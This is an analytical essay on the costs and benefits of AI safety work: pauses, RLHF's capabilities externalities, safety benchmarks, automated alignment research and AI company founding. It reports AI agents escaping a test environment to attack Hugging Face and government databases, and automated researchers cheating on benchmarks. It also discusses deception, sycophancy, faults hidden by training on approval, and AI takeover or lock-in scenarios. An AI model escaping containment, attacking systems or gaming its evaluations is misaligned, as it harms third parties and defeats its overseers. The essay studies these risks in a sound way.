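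The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled what would be best overall. His 2003 argument requires an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but in a preface to the online copy of the paper he writes that he set that analysis aside and that it "might never get done".

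### Pausing late

Bostrom advises moving quickly until someone can build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. Later gains would come more slowly.

If he is right, one point a year is the wrong figure for a late pause. Suppose a one-year pause at that stage cut AI risk by 5 points. Total risk would then fall by 1.9 points even if lost leadership added the full 3, so the pause would lower risk across the whole range. However, nobody has seen such a system, so the 5 points are as speculative as the other figures.

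Bostrom argues that an early pause could also make people less willing to stop later, when it matters more, if they decide the first pause was pointless. Amodei's criticism of the 2023 letter is consistent with this argument for waiting. But waiting works only if developers can stop at the right moment, when the pressure to continue will be strongest. Anthropic's delay of its next model is mildly encouraging because a leading company put off valuable work, but the delay is planned to last only weeks and doesn't bind anyone else.

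The effect of a late pause also depends on whether it covers research or only public release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would do little about the dangers that worry Amodei most, because these can arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a model can help build its successor without being released.

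### What supporters and opponents answer

Amodei opposes a full pause. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who wants stronger measures, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that America's lead is larger than Amodei thinks and that there are ways to manage the danger of losing it. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, Amodei is worried only about losing the lead; if not, he must think that the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he expects that risk to be small.

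Including everyone would require enforcement, which has its own risks. Bostrom warns that a government ban might exempt the military and so shift AI towards weapons and secrecy. A worldwide ban strong enough to prevent cheating might become permanent, or push the world towards totalitarian control. In the two-year example, suppose enforcement prevents the harm from lost leadership and raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 81.8%. If enforcement also made the future 2.2% less valuable, the gain would vanish.

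Supporters of a slowdown can reply that Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire without estimating how likely any of them is. Several depend on the pause being badly designed, which careful lawmakers might avoid. He also grants that even a failed campaign for a pause might do good, for example by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

Other critics distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he proposed a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the government. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also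 expects the largest companies to write rules that keep competitors out. Amodei agrees with Karpf that self-regulation is not enough, which is why he wants a law. That law would apply only to the leading developers, which partly answers Le Pogam because smaller firms would not bear its costs.

Any agreement to slow down also depends on companies being able to check on one another. Embedded evaluators are supposed to make that possible, but Mowshowitz thinks companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't confirm that a company has slowed down, its rivals have a reason to keep going.

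## Training AI on human feedback, a safety method that improved products

Safety research may have harms that are less obvious than those of slowing AI down, because it may also make AI systems more powerful or bring them sooner. These effects are called capabilities externalities. McAleese lists safety research among the "robustly positive" actions because it is "unlikely to backfire", though he warns in the same paper that one missed consideration can turn a helpful act into a harmful one. Critics offer reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a counterexample. Researchers who worried about AI catastrophe developed the method, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

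### How the method works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It can then write fluently, but it tends to continue a request instead of answering it. RLHF changes this in three steps:

1. People write good responses to sample requests, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several responses to one request, and people judge which are better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgements by giving each response a score.
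3. The first model writes many more responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

In the usual version, the reward model treats the chance that a person prefers response A to response B as

e^(*r*ₐ) / (e^(*r*ₐ) + e^(*r*ᵦ))

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Nobody has to write down what makes a response good, and people only have to judge a small share of the responses used in training.

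Paul Christiano began working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI in 2017 and published a paper on it with colleagues that year. He expected the simplest ways of aligning AI to rely on people judging what it does. He also expected this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could study and fix these problems. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. It then used RLHF in InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and in ChatGPT later that year.

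### How much sooner

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, argues that the early work did more good than harm. He reasons that researchers can learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that the same ingredients are used in more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

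A reader named Oliver gave the largest estimate in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT added about $10 billion to AI investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF. Christiano first found the $10 billion unreasonable, but was probably happy to accept it once Oliver explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when Reuters reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

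They also disagree about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thinks a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Oliver doubts that such a model would have been safe to sell. He points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023 and which some observers guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another reader replied that Microsoft may just have trained it poorly, so the example is weak evidence that RLHF was needed.

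If other researchers would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the early work did less harm and less good. Christiano replies that developing a method sooner lets people start on the next problem sooner. However, he concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed on models the size of GPT-3, and that he had underestimated the size it needed by a factor of about 100. He says the most compelling argument against the work's impact is that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

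### The break-even point

Whether a few weeks matter depends on how much risk they add. Let *b* be the existential risk that a piece of research removes, *a* the risk that each month of acceleration adds, both in percentage points, and *m* the number of months by which the research brings powerful AI forward. Total risk changes by

*a* × *m* − *b*

so the research does harm if *m* is greater than *b* / *a*.

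If McAleese's guess of one point a year is right, losing a month of alignment research adds about 0.083 points of risk. Acceleration of 0.1 / 0.083 = 1.2 months, or about five weeks, would then cancel the benefit of research that removes 0.1 points. The table shows how many months of acceleration would cancel the benefit under other assumptions.

| Risk the research removes | A lost year adds 0.2 points | A lost year adds 1 point | A lost year adds 5 points |
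|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.6 months | 0.12 months | 0.02 months |
| 0.1 points | 6 months | 1.2 months | 0.24 months |
| 1 point | 60 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |

Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, at most four weeks, is below the five-week break-even point in the middle of the table, and Oliver's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is above it. If RLHF accounts for half of Oliver's figure, its share is four to eight weeks, which could be above or below the break-even point.

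The five-week limit may be too generous, because 0.1 points is a lot for one project to remove. On McAleese's figures, the whole field takes 1.2 months to remove that much. A project that contributes 1% of a year's progress removes 0.01 points, and less than four days of acceleration would cancel that. Christiano guessed that his own work caused a few days of acceleration.

How much harm a lost month does depends on when it is lost. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If ChatGPT only shortened the period before that, each lost month did little harm, and the first column may be the right one. If it also drew in money and competitors that will shorten the final few years, the third column is closer, and losing a week is enough to cancel a benefit of 0.1 points. Christiano adds that holding RLHF back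 would have produced an overhang, so most of the time gained would have been lost again later. Counting the 0.1 points a year that other dangers add during a delay raises the middle figure only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.3 months.

Suppose someone thinks that RLHF removed between 0.02 and 0.5 points of risk and brought powerful AI forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. If each lost year adds one point of risk, RLHF changed total risk by between −0.49 and +0.31 points, so maximality permits her to support the research or oppose it. These extremes may be unrealistic, though, because they pair a large benefit with a small acceleration, or the reverse. A method that makes AI systems do what people want reliably enough to remove 0.5 points of risk would probably also sell well, so a large benefit is likely to come with a large acceleration.

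### Direct effects and side effects

Christiano thinks people should expect safety research to speed up AI progress only slightly by accident, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed it up, and work alongside many people who are. The same arithmetic, applied to the whole field, supports him. Suppose that alignment research makes AI progress 1% faster for ten years. Powerful AI would then arrive about 1.2 months sooner, adding 0.1 points of risk, but on McAleese's figures the research would also remove ten points over the same decade.

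The benefit is so much larger because the harm of losing a month is mainly the loss of the research people would have done in it. If that were the only harm, the acceleration would outweigh the research only if the field brought powerful AI forward by more time than it had spent working. A single project can still be far from the average, and Oliver argues that RLHF was. He expects the effects of products to be very uneven, with the most successful one accounting for a large share of the total.

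Oliver worried even more about the number of companies building powerful AI than about speed, because Google and Microsoft seemed less careful to him than the existing laboratories, and their involvement might make regulation harder. Another reader suggested that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden advances could make the public more willing to regulate. Christiano thought it might be good for the public to wake up to AI earlier. The overall effect is therefore a case of complex cluelessness.

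Many small side effects tend to cancel out if they are independent, but they can outweigh the direct benefit if most of them are harmful. Suppose that research directly removes 0.1 points of risk and has ten side effects of 0.02 points each. If each is equally likely to help or harm, independently of the others, their expected total is zero and they typically add up to about 0.06 points in one direction or the other. But if all ten are harmful, they add 0.2 points of risk, twice the direct benefit. Faster progress, more investment and more competitors are likely to occur together because they all follow from a product's success.

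*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives another reason to take diffuse effects seriously. Engineers who study accidents in complex systems, such as chemical plants, now look beyond a single root cause and ask how competition, pressure to produce and the organisation's attitude to safety contributed. Diffuse effects can be good as well as harmful, since research can make safety features cheaper or safety work more respected.

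Research can also do harm by causing complacency, even if it doesn't speed anything up. RLHF trains a system to produce responses that people approve of, so it may hide the system's faults from them. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study them, and that without RLHF companies would fix the visible faults in some cruder way. This is a good answer for researchers who look for hidden faults, but it is less reassuring about a company that stops looking once its product behaves well.

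### Measuring capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and general capabilities. Researchers would measure how much a method advances a safety goal and how much it improves ordinary abilities such as accuracy or reasoning. The most cautious would choose methods that hardly affect those abilities. They cite RLHF as an example of a method with predictable side effects on capabilities. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code can make a model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training on more basic human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

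They also reject the claim that safety researchers need to advance capabilities to study future risks. They argue that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on and that other people will build the more capable models. Christiano's experience partly supports them, since much of his follow-up work had to wait for larger models. But their test would miss some of the harm that his critics attribute to RLHF. If a method stops a model from insulting customers but leaves its test scores unchanged, the model is still easier to sell, and the extra revenue can pay for larger models.

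In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. They used it as a capability score because it explained about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. They counted correlations below 40% as low and compared the rest with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 67.5%.

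| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| People like the model's answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| An AI judge likes its answers in a conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| It recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| It answers hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
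| It resists tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Even within one topic, the correlation can depend heavily on the measure. Two common ways of scoring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%.

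The study shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests. It does not show that safety research makes models more capable. Showing that would require testing the same model before and after applying a method. The finding matters more for the benefit in the break-even calculation, because larger models would probably have achieved some of RLHF's gains on tests of human preference anyway. However, the negative correlations identify problems that larger models made worse, where research had more to add. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurements as training methods change.

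### When AI systems do the research

In 2026 AI systems began doing some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reached its full ability. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after a further five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

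Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, presented this as automated research beating humans. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The task also shows how hard it is to separate safety from capability, because the score measures how much of the strong model's ability the training brings out. A method that did this reliably would help people supervise advanced AI and be worth a lot of money to any company selling it.

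In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents try to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a test they had never seen and to larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the humans couldn't, and because the reported score was the best of about 150 attempts.

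Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They did not reject methods that raised those scores, so passing the check doesn't show that a method has no capabilities externality. They also note that fixing one fault can worsen another. For example, training a model to respond consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. In another test, they used an agent to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and rejected any method that made one of the ten faults significantly worse. In about 60 hours, the model's score on a behavioural audit reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

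Automation that makes alignment researchers more productive increases what a project can achieve, but it also makes each month of delay more valuable. If it tripled every researcher's output, a project worth 0.1 points would be worth 0.3, a lost month would lose 0.25 points instead of 0.083, and the break-even point would still be 1.2 months. Agents can speed up capabilities research too, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because feedback on it is harder to get.

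*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how alignment research done by AI agents could backfire even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Someone has to combine the evidence into a judgement about whether the next system is safe. Many of the steps have no clear right answer, and people are systematically bad at judging them. Training on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The result could be a convincing safety assessment that leads a company to release a dangerous system. This extends the complacency objection to RLHF to the research that is supposed to catch the faults.

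Evidence from agents with the same training may contain the same mistakes. If five tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all fail together because they rely on the same false assumption, the chance is 20%. An assessor who wrongly treated the tests as independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of more than 600.

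Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is this hard to check. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. But their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and had fixed benchmarks to aim at. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied the creation of new benchmarks instead and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents aren't good enough at finding where an AI system has cheated.

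## Founding AI companies in the name of safety

RLHF sped up AI progress as a side effect, but OpenAI and Anthropic build more capable AI systems as their main business. The founders of both companies gave safety as a reason for starting them. Founding these companies may have reduced or increased the risk from AI by more than any single research project has. OpenAI is now eleven years old, so people on either side of this question can check their predictions against a long record.

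### What the founders promised

In December 2015, OpenAI presented itself as a non-profit that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders thought human-level AI could do enormous good, or enormous harm if people built or used it incorrectly. Their safeguard was freedom from financial pressure, supported by $1 billion in pledges from donors including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They also planned to encourage publication and share any patents with the world.

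The announcement mentioned safety only briefly. In it, OpenAI said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced this text, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". This is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its mind, since it may only have tidied the sentence.

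Anthropic was founded in 2021 with safety as its central focus. Several of its founders had already done a lot to speed up AI. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which showed that AI systems improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

### Why a careful developer might want to lead

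One argument for founding such companies is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. Anthropic thinks the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers without such models could neither study the problems nor prove to others that they exist. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the early stages, subject to safety limits. Christiano's trouble with smaller models in his RLHF work supports the claim that some safety methods need large ones.

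Another argument is that an AI company can influence its competitors, which Amodei calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

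The most important argument for founding these companies is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to be in front than a careless one. Amodei concludes that a company like Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

### What critics predicted

Critics expected the companies' incentives to override their intentions. Andy Matuschak complains in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* that Anthropic's essay hardly discusses incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster. He also asks why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

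Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic influences its rivals, but thinks it draws them into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains make up for the race to superintelligence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he also objects to Amodei's premise that others will go ahead regardless. Anyone who believes this has a reason to start building AI, and each new developer makes the premise more likely to be true.

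Anyone who trusts himself more than the current leader can argue that a careful company should lead AI development. OpenAI's founders meant it to be the careful institution. People who had trained its best-known early model then started Anthropic, and Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI, now runs a third competitor, xAI. If each group overestimates its own caution, new companies add competition without making the field more careful.

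Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that autumn, and Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The delay shows that the company was willing to give up an early lead, but also that one company's restraint couldn't keep such products off the market for long.

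### Money and speed

OpenAI's donors expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their $1 billion in the first few years. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital that year, with half of it, about $183 billion, linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors might have put much of that money into other AI developers if neither company existed.

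The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

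In the middle of this period, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The acceleration had already begun, so it would be unfair to take it as a sign that he didn't mean it. But Anthropic, founded out of concern for safety, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which fits the critics' prediction. This finding doesn't establish how much Anthropic sped up the whole field, since its rivals also use AI to build AI.

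Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up in its AI development would give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### The policies that rivals copied

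In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to apply stricter safeguards to any model that passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says in a review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It also says that more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans before the AI summit in Paris. California, New York and the EU have since started to require such frameworks from leading developers.

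This is the best evidence for the race to the top. The timing fits, although the account is Anthropic's own, and rivals may have acted partly because they expected regulation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also supported the state laws in California and New York and another in Illinois. It is less clear how much risk the frameworks remove. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy the California law and kept its real policy separate, which suggests that a company can comply without changing much.

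The policy did less well at persuading governments to act together. Anthropic hoped that a model reaching a threshold would alert everyone to the danger, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

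### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. The company then dropped that rule, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic explained more fully that the higher levels of the policy would have required things no company can do alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which is currently impossible according to a RAND study. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

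By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

The rewrite is strong evidence for the prediction that commitments weaken under competition, since the company gave competition as a reason. It doesn't show that the policy had no effect. Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025, as the policy required, and says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions. Later in 2026 it delayed its next model by several weeks, although its own rules no longer required a pause. But if rivals copied the policy when it was strict, they may also copy the weaker version.

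### Agents that broke into other systems

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was one of at least 80 incidents and that some agents gained access to government databases of sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but no court has tested his allegations.

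OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Amodei partly agrees, writing that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

However, the reply is a weak defence of the decision to found OpenAI. A careful developer is supposed to be safer than the company that would otherwise have led. If the problem is the same everywhere, that advantage is smaller than the founders hoped. Companies are hard to compare because they report such incidents unevenly. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed them weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company that looked less hard for escaped agents, or did not disclose them, would appear to have a better record.

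### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised to match him. The table compares what followed for two of the evaluators. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

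| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to what the agreed questions need |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
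| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR, but its other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good partners but didn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

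Outside evaluators are a better sign of influence than the published frameworks, because they can find things a company would prefer to hide. Altman made his promise after Anthropic made its own, which fits the idea of a race to the top, but the attack on Hugging Face had also put OpenAI under pressure. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and they choose their own evaluators.

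### What the record leaves open

Let *x* be the amount by which founding a company raises the chance that a careful developer leads, and *s* the extra risk, in percentage points, if a careless one leads instead. Let *g* be the risk removed by safety practices that rivals copy, and *m* the number of years by which the company brings powerful AI forward, including through the money and competitors it attracts. On McAleese's guess that a lost year of research adds one point of risk, founding the company changes total risk by

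1 × *m* − *x* × *s* − *g*

Suppose *m* is between 0.5 and 3 years, *x* between 0.1 and 0.4, and *g* between 0 and 0.5 points. The table shows the change in risk, in percentage points, for three values of *s*.

| Extra risk if a careless developer leads | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | −4 | +2 |
| 2 points | −0.8 | +2.8 |
| 0 points | 0 | +3 |

The dropped promise and the escaped agents are evidence about *s* because they show how a supposedly careful developer behaves under pressure. If such developers are no safer than their rivals, founding one does no net good. The copied frameworks suggest that *g* is above zero, but no one can say by how much.

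There is much less evidence about *x* and *m*, because both compare the actual world with one in which the company never started. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier, and that the plan to lead has therefore worked. But *x* is the difference their founding made, and Google might have led without them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, came from Google. Google might have built the same systems more slowly and kept them private, or built them just as fast with less concern for safety.

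The formula also treats any reduction in the risk of AI catastrophe as good for the far future. Whether it is good depends on how a future controlled by humans would compare with one controlled by AI systems, and eleven years of company history provide no evidence about that.

### Whether a decade of evidence narrows the range

The case for saying yes is that some views that were reasonable in 2015 no longer are, such as the view that a non-profit developer could stay free of financial pressure, or that rivals would ignore a competitor's safety policy. People who held those views have had to change their estimates of *s* and *g*. For someone who lowered *s* from 10 points to 2, the best case would shrink from −4 to −0.8, and the founding would look more likely to have done harm, though the sign of its effect would still be undetermined.

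The case against drawing a conclusion from this record is that both sides can explain most of what happened. Defenders expected rivals to copy Anthropic's policy, but critics can say that rivals copied only the parts that demanded little of them. Critics expected the promise to pause to fail, but defenders can say that an honest company revised a rule it had learned was unworkable. Evidence that is equally likely on both views gives no reason to move towards either.

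Suppose that one distribution in a person's set gives an 80% probability that founding Anthropic lowered total risk, another gives 20%, and the possible benefit and harm are equally large. The expected effect is then good only if the probability is above one half. If the record is three times as likely when the founding raised the risk as when it lowered it, the probabilities fall to about 57% and 8%, which are still on opposite sides of one half. The record would have to be more than four times as likely to bring both below one half.

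Three independent pieces of evidence, each 1.6 times as likely if the founding did harm as if it helped, are together about four times as likely. However, the main pieces here are not independent, because commercial pressure may be a common cause of the faster development, the dropped promise and the escaped agents. People may also disagree about which way the evidence points. If the record is three times as likely under the optimistic distribution when the founding helped, and three times as likely under the pessimistic one when it did harm, the range widens from 20–80% to 8–92%.

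The founding of OpenAI is easier to judge from the record than the founding of Anthropic. OpenAI's founders argued that freedom from financial pressure would keep it careful, and it no longer has that freedom. Anthropic's founders always expected commercial competition and claimed only that they would handle it better than others, which is harder to refute. Even for OpenAI, the evidence only covers how the company turned out. Whether founding it did more good than harm also depends on what Google and others would have done without it.

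Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice in time. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, that would be much better evidence than anything in the record so far, because the critics' theory predicts that it won't stop.

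## Chip export controls and safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. In Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario, an authoritarian country develops superintelligence with enough of a lead to dominate the world. Its leader suppresses rival ideologies, an AI police force stops rebellions before they start, and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before he dies, he passes control to a superintelligent system that shares his goals, possibly a digital copy of his brain.

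Governments can try to influence which country leads in AI, as the United States does when it restricts chip exports to China. Governments and companies can also make it harder for any small group, in any country, to seize power with AI. Either approach can be known to do good in the long run only if its effects last and someone can tell which outcome is better.

### How a regime could outlast its rulers

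Rulers have always eventually lost control of the future because they die, can't choose the values of the next generation, and can't build institutions that reliably follow their wishes afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all three limits.

MacAskill's main example is a self-enforcing constitution. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it, and makes every military and police robot obey it. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

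He describes several other ways in which values could last:

- Digital minds, or people whose medicine has stopped ageing, could hold power for millions of years.
- Rulers could design AI systems, and eventually children, to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need surveillance.
- People could alter their own minds so that no evidence would ever change a belief.
- If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that settle them first could keep them indefinitely.

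A ruler doesn't need all this at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years can use them to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how fast the danger shrinks. Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in the first period, and that this chance halves in each later one. The probability that it never falls is

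0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the regime's chance of falling instead stays at 10% per period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will certainly fall eventually.

One objection to the idea that values could be locked in is that almost everything in history has changed, including regimes that were meant to last. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. This analogy shows only that past change is compatible with future stability. The case that lock-in could happen depends on the technology. A constitution enforced by AGI works only if people can give the AGI detailed goals and check that it has kept them. If they can't, an attempt to lock in human values is more likely to end in AI takeover.

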